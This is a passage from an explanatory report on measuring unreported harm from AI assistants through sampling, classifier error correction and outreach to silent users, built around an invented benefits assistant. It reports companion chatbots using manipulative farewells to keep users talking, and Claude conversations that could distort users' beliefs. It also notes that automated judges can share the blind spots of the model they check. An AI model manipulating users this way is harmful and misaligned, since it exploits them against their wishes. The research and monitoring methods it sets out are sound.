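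*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports better evidence from Microsoft, where trained judges watched recordings of whole search sessions, including some with AI-written answers on the results page. The judges considered 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned searches successful and 6.5% of searches with a click unsuccessful. The sample overrepresented difficult sessions, so neither figure applies to all searches.

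The researchers then trained a model to tell good abandonment from bad. A search had probably succeeded if the user spent some time on the results page, scrolled little and didn't reword the search. The model's accuracy, averaged over successful and failed searches, was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for comparing two versions of a search engine across many users, but much less useful for judging whether one person found what they needed.

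In one Microsoft experiment, a new way of ranking results brought more clicks but less predicted good abandonment. Judged by clicks alone, the change would have looked like a clear improvement, but Hwang and colleagues report that the team investigated further.

Even the judges had to infer success from what searchers did, since nobody asked them. Someone who believed a wrong answer and left could therefore count as a success.

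### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Some products try to stop people from leaving, which makes departures harder to interpret. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. They first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots and found farewells in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that a goodbye is a "voluntary signal" that a company is tempted to exploit.

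The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with six popular apps and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some implied the user needed permission to leave. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did this.

To see whether manipulative replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies.

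| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average extra seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demands a response | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

People stayed because the hint of one more thing made them curious or because other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of people who kept talking, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

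In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale up to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the chatbot pretended to grab the user and 70 after it said it needed her. After the hint of one more thing, it was 43, which is not significantly different from the neutral farewell. The reply that kept people longest therefore did not seem to make readers more inclined to quit the app.

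De Freitas and colleagues measured extra minutes and stated intentions, but did not track whether anyone left an app for good. Their results are still a reason to distrust some measures of engagement. Kireyev's measure counts a person as continuing the conversation even if they answer "weirdo" when a chatbot tries to keep them from leaving. If a company keeps users longer by making it unpleasant to leave, its churn figures could improve while it treats users worse.

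### Departures from the invented benefits assistant

In the invented deployment, 40% of harmed users and 20% of everyone else leave during the period.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmed users who leave | 720 | 480 | 1,200 |
| Other users who leave | 17,640 | 1,760 | 19,400 |
| All users who leave | 18,360 | 2,240 | 20,600 |
| Share of users who leave | 20.4% | 22.4% | 20.6% |
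| Share of leavers who were harmed | 3.9% | 21.4% | 5.8% |

Group B's churn is 2 percentage points higher than group A's. With this many users, chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a gap (the 95% interval is about 1.1 to 2.9 points). Churn is better than complaints at showing a difference between the groups, because the complaint rates of 0.10% and 0.12% are too close to tell apart.

But the gap doesn't show that the assistant harmed anyone. Group B's churn would be just as high if none of its members had been harmed but they left more often for another reason, perhaps because a charity had launched a rival service in their language. The gap could also disappear if members of group B were a little more loyal. If 18% of the unharmed and 38% of the harmed left, their churn would be 20.4%, the same as group A's.

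Reading the conversations of people who left would help settle the question. In a random sample of 100 people who left group B, about 21 would have received harmful advice, compared with about 4 in a sample of the same size from group A. A reviewer who knew the benefit rules could spot the pattern quickly.

If the developer suspects a particular fault, it can make a matched comparison. Suppose 600 people received the same wrong advice about part-time earnings, and 600 similar people asked the same question and got the right answer. About 240 of the first group would leave and 120 of the second. That is strong evidence that the fault drives people away, as long as the two groups are alike. With only 20 people in each group, the same rates would give 8 and 4 departures, and chance could easily explain the difference.

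Churn also understates how many people the assistant harmed. Of the 3,000 harmed users, 1,800 (60%) stayed, so they don't appear among the departures. The other 1,200 left, but 600 harmed users would have left anyway if they had otherwise behaved like everyone else. The harm therefore caused only about 600 of the 20,600 departures, and even a perfect estimate of those extra departures would equal one fifth of the number of people harmed.

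Suppose the company then added a companion-style farewell that persuaded more harmed users to stay, cutting the share who left from 40% to 25%. Churn would fall to 20.1% in group A and 20.6% in group B, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The assistant would still have harmed 3,000 people, and the company would have lost its best evidence that something was wrong in group B.

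## Proactive sampling: checking users who reported nothing

Complaints and churn both depend on how harmed people react. Proactive sampling avoids that problem because the developer picks users or conversations at random and checks them whether or not anyone reported a fault. Someone who left quietly after one bad answer is as likely to be picked as someone who complains every week.

### Reading, classifying and asking

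There are three main ways to check on users who reported nothing. People who know the subject can read randomly drawn conversations, a language model can classify many more of them, or the product can show a short survey to random users.

Human reviewers can find harm that the user never noticed. A former benefits adviser would recognise wrong advice about part-time earnings even if the user had thanked the assistant for it. Reading is slow, so human samples tend to be small. A classifier can cover all the traffic, but it may make the same mistakes about the rules as the assistant. A survey can uncover events that the transcript doesn't record, such as a letter from the benefits office, but only if users know something went wrong and choose to answer.

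| | People who noticed the harm but said nothing | People harmed without knowing it | People who have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Yes, if the conversation shows the fault | Yes, if the reviewer knows the right answer | Yes, while the developer keeps their conversations |
| Automated classification | Yes, apart from the classifier's misses | Only if the classifier can recognise the error | Yes, while the developer keeps their conversations |
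| Survey inside the product | Yes, if they answer | No | No |

The last column matters for silent exit because a survey of current users misses the people who left. At the end of the period in the invented deployment, 1,800 harmed users and 77,600 others still use the benefits assistant. If the developer surveyed only those people, and all of them answered and knew whether they had been harmed, it would find a harm rate of 2.3% instead of the true 3%. In practice, many people would also ignore the survey, which adds another bias unless the developer follows up with them.

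If an agency's AI system rejects a claimant who never used it, none of these methods reaches her. The agency would have to review a random sample of its decisions instead.

### How many users to check

Suppose the developer picks 1,000 of the assistant's 100,000 users at random, and reviewers who make no mistakes read all their conversations. They should find about 30 harmed users, or 3%. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p in a sample of n people is

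p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives roughly 1.9% to 4.1%, or 1,900 to 4,100 harmed users in total. The 102 complaints alone were consistent with any total from 102 to 100,000.

The width of the interval depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of users, so a sample of 1,000 people would give a company with 100 million users almost as precise an estimate as it would give a smaller company. Halving the width requires a sample four times as large.

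A simple random sample is less useful for comparing groups. Only about 100 of the 1,000 people would come from group B, which is too few for a precise estimate. The developer can do better by drawing 500 people from each group:

| Sample | Harm rate in group A | Harm rate in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users at random | 2% ± 0.9 points | 12% ± 6.4 points |
| 500 users from each group | 2% ± 1.2 points | 12% ± 2.8 points |

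With the second sample, the estimated gap between the groups is 10 points, give or take about 3. The gap did not appear in complaints at all, and churn differed by only 2 points, which could have had other causes.

The developer must then weight the groups by their real sizes. About 70 users in the second sample, or 7%, would be harmed, but this overstates the overall harm rate because group B makes up half of the sample and only a tenth of the users. The weighted rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%, and its interval is almost the same as before.

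This design requires the developer to know which groups to compare. The developer can easily see a message's language in a log, but usually can't see whether the user has a disability. A simple random sample can still help without that knowledge, since 12 of its 30 harmed users would come from group B and a reviewer might notice that many of the bad answers were in the same language.

It also matters whether the developer samples users or conversations. Suppose 3% of users were harmed, users averaged eight conversations each, and each harmed user had one harmful conversation. Only about 0.4% of conversations would then be harmful, so a sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about four of them. A sample of 1,000 users would include about 30 who were harmed, but reviewers would have to read about 8,000 conversations.

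### Rare harm and the rule of three

A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would probably not appear in a sample of 1,000. The formula above would then give 0% ± 0, which understates the uncertainty.

When a sample of n people contains no cases, statisticians use the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule gives a 95% interval for the true rate of 0 to 3/n. It works because, if the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − p) to the power n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

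If reviewers checked 1,000 users and found no cases of a particular harm, that harm could still affect up to 0.3% of users, or 300 in every 100,000. To show that it affected fewer than one in 10,000, they would need to check about 30,000 users and find no cases.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If reviewers catch only 80% of cases, the upper limit rises to 3/(0.8 × n), or 0.375% for 1,000 users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, and that regulatory guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. Like complaints about a chatbot, these reports miss harm to people who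 don't report it.

A small random sample can still reveal harm that is common within a small group. The 500 third-language users from the earlier example could easily send no complaints, although the assistant harmed 60 of them. A competent reviewer who checked 25 of the 500 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one harmed user.

### Correcting for an imperfect reviewer

Real reviewers and classifiers make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of harmed users they correctly flag, and specificity is the share of unharmed users they correctly clear. Suppose a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity checks everyone who used the benefits assistant:

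| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed users | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Unharmed users | 1,940 | 95,060 | 97,000 |
| All users | 4,340 | 95,660 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 4.3% of users, and 45% of those flags are false. It wrongly flags only a small share of unharmed users, but there are so many of them that this produces many false flags.

A developer who knows both error rates can recover the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that the flagged users are a mixture of correct and false flags:

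flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the corrected rate is (0.0434 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0234/0.78 = 3%. The correction gives the right total, but the developer still can't tell which flagged users were harmed.

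The correction is also fragile when harm is rare. Suppose the developer estimated specificity by having experts label 100 conversations with unharmed users, and the classifier got 98 of them right. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99.4%. A specificity of 99.4% would give a corrected harm rate of 4.7%, while 93% would give a negative rate, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) ran into this problem when it checked whether language models recommended items that were missing from a catalogue. For one set of films, it estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

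In that study, the form showed human labellers the automated judge's verdict, which could have nudged them towards agreeing with it. A developer who wants an unbiased estimate of a classifier's errors should hide its verdict from the people checking it.

Low sensitivity causes a different problem, because the classifier then undercounts defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automated judge for an AI agent that handles transactions caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases with no false alarms, the true rate would be about 50%. The paper offers this as a rough illustration, because it measured the share of defect types caught and not the share of individual defects. In one setting the judge flagged nothing, so there was no flagged rate to scale up. A dashboard may therefore show almost no problems only because the classifier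 misses them.

### When the classifier works less well for one group

The correction assumes that the error rates are the same for everyone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to make this assumption when it used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The researchers measured the classifier's errors on pairs with at least one comment from an AI review, then applied the same error rates to pairs written entirely by people. They call the assumption plausible but untested.

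The assumption could easily fail for the benefits assistant. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of harm in group A but only 50% in group B, because it is worse at reading the second language. It would flag 7.8% of group B. A developer who corrected that figure using 80% sensitivity would estimate a harm rate of 7.4%, when the true rate is 12%. To avoid this, the developer would need human experts to label enough conversations from each group to measure the classifier's errors separately.

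They would also have to label some conversations that the classifier didn't flag, to find out what it had missed. In the example, 1,000 unflagged users would include about six harmed ones.

Another approach combines a small human sample with classification of all the traffic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a version called PPI++:

estimate = harm rate found by humans + λ × (flagged rate in all traffic − flagged rate in the human sample)

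The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose experts check 1,000 users and find that 3.5% were harmed. The classifier flags 4.8% of the same 1,000 people but only 4.34% of all users, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many harmed people by chance. With λ at 0.55, the estimate falls to 3.5 + 0.55 × (4.34 − 4.8) = 3.2%. For the benefits assistant, this adjustment would narrow the margin of error from about 1.1 points to 0.8 without more human review.

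When the assistant is updated, a developer can reuse the classifier's measured error rates, provided the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on the new version's answers. But PPI++ needs fresh human labels for each version.

### Suicidal planning in ChatGPT conversations

AI companies have begun to publish estimates based on all or much of their traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three for ChatGPT:

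| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week. Few of them would be likely to give feedback with a thumbs-down button.

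OpenAI developed detailed guides to what such conversations look like, reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts, and used them to measure real traffic. It warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It adds that detecting rare conversations means accepting some false alarms, just as a very accurate test for a rare disease can still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

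The announcement gives no error rates for the detection system, so outsiders can't correct the figures for them. The classifier from the benefits example would be useless here because, with a true rate of 0.15%, about 94% of its flags would be false. Even with 99.9% specificity, nearly half its flags would be false, and it would flag 0.22% of users.

These figures also measure users' distress, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Most of these users may have received a good answer. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't give the rate before or after, so we can't work out how many people in distress received a poor response. Deciding what counts as poor is also difficult, since the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

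### Disempowering conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues tried to measure something closer to harm. Besides the rated conversations described earlier, they studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really her own, or act against her values.

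A small model first removed conversations where distortion was very unlikely, such as purely technical tasks. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for distortion in the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user might hand over most of her decisions. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for him.

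| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The second column can exceed the first because it includes cases of moderate potential. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

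User ratings would not have exposed these conversations. In the separate sample of rated conversations, all three types received a higher share of thumbs-up than average when the potential was moderate or severe. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that users tend to see such exchanges favourably at the time. The low ratings mentioned earlier, from users who regretted what they had done, would have added little, because a classifier or a reader could have found the same regret in the transcript.

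The low rates could be wrong in either direction. When Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level, but a severe case rated as moderate would count as within one level. The first model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations and missed the rest. False alarms, on the other hand, could make the rates too high. The 95% interval for distorted beliefs that showed signs of having taken hold is narrow, at 0.045–0.052%, but it accounts for sampling error, not classifier error. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if no one had been harmed.

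### Faults that automated judges miss

Research by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, published in September 2026, suggests that developers still need to hear from users even if classifiers can check every conversation. As described earlier, users' remarks helped models fix faults that the models had missed on their own, and an automated judge often failed to detect the improvement.

When the researchers planted an error in an otherwise unchanged answer, the judge preferred the original at least 96% of the time. But when it compared two full rewrites by the larger model, only one of which had fixed the error, it picked the right one 54.6% of the time. The rewrites differed in many other ways, and the judge seemed to give too much weight to style.

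The researchers also found that a model was worse at judging faults that it couldn't fix without help. They divided the planted errors into those the larger model could repair alone and those it could repair only after feedback, then asked it to compare rewrites by a smaller model. It chose the corrected rewrite 87.7% of the time for the first set and 72.2% for the second.

A developer that uses the same model, or a similar one, to run a product and to check it may miss the errors that both make. If the benefits assistant wrongly tells users that part-time earnings don't count, a classifier built on the same model may approve every answer that repeats the mistake. The flagged rate would then be lowest for the faults that the assistant itself fails to detect. Using a stronger judge or giving the classifier the official rules helps, but neither can replace a user who knows what happened when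 she followed the advice.

Even a vague complaint carries some of this information. In a smaller test, telling the smaller model only that its answer was wrong raised its repair rate from 49.2% to 59.5%.

The study compared pairs of answers, which is a different task from deciding whether one conversation caused harm. The result about shared blind spots also comes from planted errors, mostly in technical questions. That result is a good reason to test a classifier against human experts and users' reports, but a developer can't use it to estimate how many real faults the classifier would miss.

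### Privacy and deleted conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a user who never complained has not asked an employee to read her messages. To address this, Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool in which language models read the conversations, group similar ones and summarize each group. Researchers could study the patterns without reading individual users' messages, but they had to rely on summaries that were not always faithful to the conversations.

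Privacy rules can also bring back the bias that sampling is meant to remove. When someone rates an answer from Claude, they share the full conversation with Anthropic. If a developer let its staff read only conversations shared this way, it would measure its classifier's errors only on people who give feedback, and the classifier might make more mistakes with people who don't.

Deleting conversations has a similar effect. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time and rated ones for longer, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study changes over a year. A developer that discovered an old fault after deleting the unrated conversations might only be able to trace users who had given feedback.

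Comparing groups may require even more sensitive information, such as users' ethnicity or health. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, allows companies to use such data to detect and correct bias in some circumstances. They must show that other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The law permits this checking for AI systems in general but does not require it for systems that are not high-risk.

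### Harm after the conversation ends

A transcript shows what the assistant said, but often not what the user did next. The man who read that he need not report his part-time job might have followed the advice, or he might have called the benefits office and learned the truth. A reviewer would count him as harmed in both cases. The reviewer could also miss a user who left out an important detail and so got an answer that was right for his question but wrong for his situation.

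Sharma and colleagues believe that their figures for distortions that took hold are probably too low, because someone who regrets acting on Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. They also studied each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person who became more dependent on Claude over several weeks. OpenAI described a related difficulty in 2026, saying that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

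A developer could survey a random group of users some weeks later and ask what happened. The survey would miss the man whose overpayment came to light after six months, unless the developer waited that long. With the users' permission and the benefits office's help, the developer could instead compare a random sample of conversations with later records of overpayments and missed deadlines. This would find harm that users never connected with the assistant, but few AI developers have access to such records.

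### What EU law requires

European law will require some AI companies to look for problems instead of waiting for users to report them. Under *Article 72* of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. The company must have a written monitoring plan, and the monitoring must be proportionate to the risks.

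High-risk systems include some that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. A chatbot that only advises claimants might not be high-risk, in which case Article 72 would not apply to it.

The word "actively" suggests that a complaints inbox would not be enough. But the article does not require random sampling, set a sample size or tell companies to contact people who have left. Its stated purpose is to let the company check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which is narrower than finding out how many people the system has harmed. The European Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027, including an optional template for the monitoring plan, and this guidance could settle how much active monitoring companies must do.

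Article 72's monitoring duty formally applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it has little practical effect until the rules it depends on also apply. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements against which companies must monitor them. Those now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes, such as decisions about benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

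Many existing systems have more time to comply. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the Act covers it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so an agency could use an unchanged benefits system for years before its provider had to monitor it under Article 72.

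## Outreach: asking people who left or never responded

The developer would have to contact the man with the part-time job to learn what happened to him after he stopped using the assistant. Counterfactual outreach means contacting a random sample of people who left or said nothing, to learn what they would have reported if asked. The name is not standard, but survey statisticians would recognise most of the method as non-response follow-up. Clinics do something similar when they trace patients who have stopped coming.

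### Designing the outreach

A developer could do it in six steps:

1. List everyone who left or gave no feedback in a given period.
2. Draw a random sample from the list.
3. Draw a second random sample and leave those people alone, as a control group.
4. Ask the first sample about specific events and what happened afterwards.
5. Choose some of the people who don't answer, again at random, and try much harder to reach them.
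6. Weight the answers so that each one stands for the right number of people on the list.

The list should include silent people who still use the product, since 1,800 of the 3,000 people harmed by the invented benefits assistant stayed. It will also contain mistakes. *Patient-reported Reasons for Stopping Care or Switching Clinics in Zambia* (Sikazwe, Eshun-Wilson and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for HIV patients whom clinics had recorded as lost. Of the 1,751 people the searchers found alive, 48% were still attending their original clinic, and the clinic's own charts showed this for most of them. A chatbot developer could similarly record someone as having left when they had opened a second account.

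The control group matters because a survey can change what people do. *The Scope and Persistence of Mere-Measurement Effects* (Dholakia and Morwitz, 2002) reports a field experiment in which measuring the satisfaction of a financial business's customers changed how likely they were to leave, and the effects persisted a year later. Suppose 6% of the people the developer contacted came back to the benefits assistant, compared with 4% of the control group. The contact itself probably caused the difference of 2 percentage points, so the developer shouldn't credit those extra returns to a better product.

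The questions matter too, because someone's reason for leaving may have nothing to do with harm. Among the Zambian patients who had stopped treatment, 27.3% said work got in the way and 13.4% said they spent too long at the clinic. Those answers could help a clinic keep its patients, but they don't show who became ill. The benefits assistant's developer could ask people whether the benefits office had demanded money back in the past six months, and what they did after reading the assistant's answer. They can answer both without knowing that the advice was wrong. A reviewer can then check the conversation, if the developer still has it and the person agrees.

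### When harmed people are less likely to answer

Suppose the developer emails a random 1,000 of the 20,600 people who left the assistant. About 58 of them were harmed. They may be less willing to reply than the others, since a man who failed to report his job might worry that his answer would reach the benefits office. If 15% of harmed people and 30% of the others reply, the average result is:

| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total | Share harmed |
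|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 8.7 | 282.6 | 291.3 | 3.0% |
| Don't answer | 49.3 | 659.4 | 708.7 | 7.0% |
| Everyone emailed | 58 | 942 | 1,000 | 5.8% |

The survey gives a harm rate of 3.0%, but the true rate is 5.8%. The survey's 95% interval runs from about 1% to 5%, so it does not include the true rate. Emailing all 20,600 people would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

A comparison between groups can still reveal a difference despite this bias. If response rates were the same in both groups, the survey would show that the assistant had harmed 2.0% of the leavers in group A and 12.0% in group B. Both figures are about half the true ones, but the gap is obvious. If only 5% of the harmed members of group B replied, perhaps because the survey was in English, the group's figure would drop to 4.3% and the gap would be much easier to miss.

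### Following up a random part of the non-respondents

The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a remedy in 1946, in a paper that The American Statistician later excerpted as *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (2004). The researcher draws a second random sample from the people who didn't answer the first survey and puts much more effort into reaching them. This is called double sampling. Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, gives the formula:

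estimate = (n₁ × y₁ + n₀ × y₀₁) / n

- n is the number of people in the first sample.
- n₁ is the number who answered, and y₁ is their average answer.
- n₀ is the number who did not answer.
- y₀₁ is the average answer in the second sample, which stands for all n₀ of them.

Suppose the developer phones 200 of the 709 people who ignored its email, and all of them answer. About 14 of the 200, or 7.0%, were harmed. The estimate is then (291 × 3.0% + 709 × 7.0%) / 1,000 = 5.8%, which is correct. The 95% interval (roughly 3.3% to 8.4%) is wider because most of the estimate now depends on 200 people, but it includes the true rate.

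To estimate the total number of harmed leavers, the developer has to weight the two sets of answers differently, because each person who replied to the email represents 20.6 leavers and each person reached by telephone represents about 73.

The formula is unbiased only if everyone in the second sample answers. If the calls reached 80% of unharmed people but only 40% of harmed ones, the estimate would be 3.4%, hardly better than the one from the email alone. Smith points out that researchers rarely use the method, partly because people who have refused once are hard to persuade.

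Smith describes a survey of nurses in California and Pennsylvania in which following up with people who hadn't replied worked. The first questionnaire went to about 165,000 nurses, and the response rates in the two states were 27% and 39%. The researchers then drew a sample of 1,300 from the nurses who hadn't replied, offered them money and sent a much shorter questionnaire, which 91% answered. Smith attributes most of the increase to the shorter questionnaire, which suggests that a developer should ask former users only a few questions.

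The second sample did not always make the estimates more accurate. In California, 10.6% of the nurses it reached were men, compared with 6.0% of those who answered the first time. But both groups gave their hospitals the same average score, so the small second sample only added noise to that result. Using it made the total error more than four times that of the first survey alone. The researchers couldn't have known this without the second sample, and the difference in sex would have been a poor guide to whether the scores differed.

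### Tracing patients who stopped coming

HIV researchers have used random follow-up to find harm among people who left silently. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) reports the mortality results of the Zambian search. Clinics counted 28,111 of 165,464 patients as lost because they were more than 90 days late for an appointment. Health workers looked for a random sample of 2,892 of them using records, telephone calls and visits, and tried at least three times to find each person.

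About 17% of the lost patients had died. Before the search, the clinics' records gave a two-year death rate of 1.9% for all patients. Properly weighting the lost patients raised it to 7.0%. At one clinic, the corrected death rate was 23 times the recorded one.

Even this search left a quarter of the sampled patients unaccounted for. The death rate among lost patients would be about 13% if all of those were alive and about 38% if all were dead. A developer would rarely get this close to a full answer by email.

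*Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* shows why the weights matter. In an HIV programme in western Kenya, the recorded death rate one year after enrolment was 1.7%. Adding the deaths that outreach workers discovered raised it to 2.8%. But the workers had looked for only 1,143 of the 3,624 missing patients and learned what had happened to 621, so the 2.8% figure counted the rest as alive. After statistical adjustment, the estimate was 9.2%. A developer would make the same mistake if it added the harmed people it found through outreach to its complaint total, because that would treat everyone it never contacted as unharmed.

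### Paying Airbnb guests to leave reviews

The largest experiment close to this design comes from Airbnb. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, studied about 655,000 listings that had no reviews. Between April 2014 and May 2016, guests who had stayed at one of these listings and not reviewed it within about eight or nine days received an email. For a randomly chosen half of the listings, the email offered a $25 coupon in return for a review, and for the other half it was an ordinary reminder. Because both groups received an email, the experiment measures the effect of the coupon but can't show the effect of a reminder by itself.

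The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24.2% to 37.0%. The average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41. That drop looks tiny, but the second average mixes guests who would have reviewed anyway with guests whom the coupon persuaded. Because chance decided who got the offer, the two can be separated:

average rating of persuaded guests = (r₁ × m₁ − r₀ × m₀) / (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and m₁ are the review rate and average rating with the coupon, and r₀ and m₀ are the same figures without it. The result is (0.370 × 4.41 − 0.242 × 4.48) / 0.128, or about 4.28 stars. An earlier version of the paper, *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), reports the increase at each star level, and those increases give the same figure. About half of the extra reviews had five stars, and 4% had one or two.

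This calculation assumes that the coupon discouraged nobody from reviewing and did not change the reviews of guests who would have written one anyway. The guests it persuaded may also have rated their stays too generously. In INFORMS's *Study Using Airbnb Data Sheds Light* (2023), a press release from the publisher of the final paper, Fradkin says that reviews written for a coupon reflected worse stays than unpaid reviews with the same number of stars.

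The persuaded guests were somewhat less happy than the volunteers, as one would expect if mildly disappointed people tend to keep quiet. But 63% of guests turned down the coupon, and the experiment did not measure how they would have rated their stay. The average for all guests would be 2.3 if they had all given one star and 4.8 if they had all given five. The missing ratings may be lower. Among guests offered the coupon, those who left a review were less likely to have complained to Airbnb's customer service than those who left none, so Fradkin and Holtz conclude that many poor stays went unreviewed.

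The extra reviews did little for Airbnb's business. Listings in the coupon group received up to 1% more bookings for a while, but the stays were shorter, so total nights sold did not change. Most listings soon got a review from another guest, and the coupon brought the median first review forward by only six days. Airbnb also showed a listing's average star rating only after it had three ratings, and rounded it to the nearest half star, which hid most of the difference in ratings.

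Neither reason applies to a developer who is looking for faults. The benefits assistant's developer would read the individual answers instead of publishing an average, and someone else might take much longer than six days to report a fault that affects only group B.

### People who still refuse

If volunteers are happy and people who respond only for a coupon are less happy, then people who refuse the coupon may be unhappier still. Researchers can rarely check this kind of extrapolation, but Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) could in *Selection in Surveys*, because they were able to look up the people who never answered.

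Norway's statistics agency surveyed a random sample of adults about work during the first Covid lockdown. It randomly assigned people rewards ranging from nothing to a 10% chance of a payment card worth about $110. Participation rose from 45.7% with no reward to about 52% with the two highest rewards. Official records showed what had happened to the jobs and earnings of everyone in the sample, including those who didn't take part. The higher rewards made the bias worse, because the people they brought in differed even more from the non-participants than those who took part for less.

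Dutz and colleagues explain this by dividing the non-participants into those who saw the invitation and declined, and those who never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions. Money can persuade only people who have read the offer, but a reminder can reach people who missed it. For the benefits assistant, one former user might have deleted the email in anger while another never found it in her spam folder. The answers of people who responded to money would be a poor guide to the experience of either.

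Randomly varying the reward for responding is still a cheap way to detect bias. If average answers differ between reward levels, willingness to respond must be related to the answers, provided the money itself doesn't change what people say. But the test is weak when the harm is rare. Suppose a larger reward raised the response rate from 15% to 25% among harmed leavers and from 30% to 40% among the rest. The harm rate among respondents would rise from 3.0% to 3.7%. To distinguish that difference from chance, the developer would need to contact about 14,000 people at each reward level, but there were only 20,600 leavers. The developer would learn more by telephoning 200 non-respondents.

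### Recall emails to students on an AI-taught course

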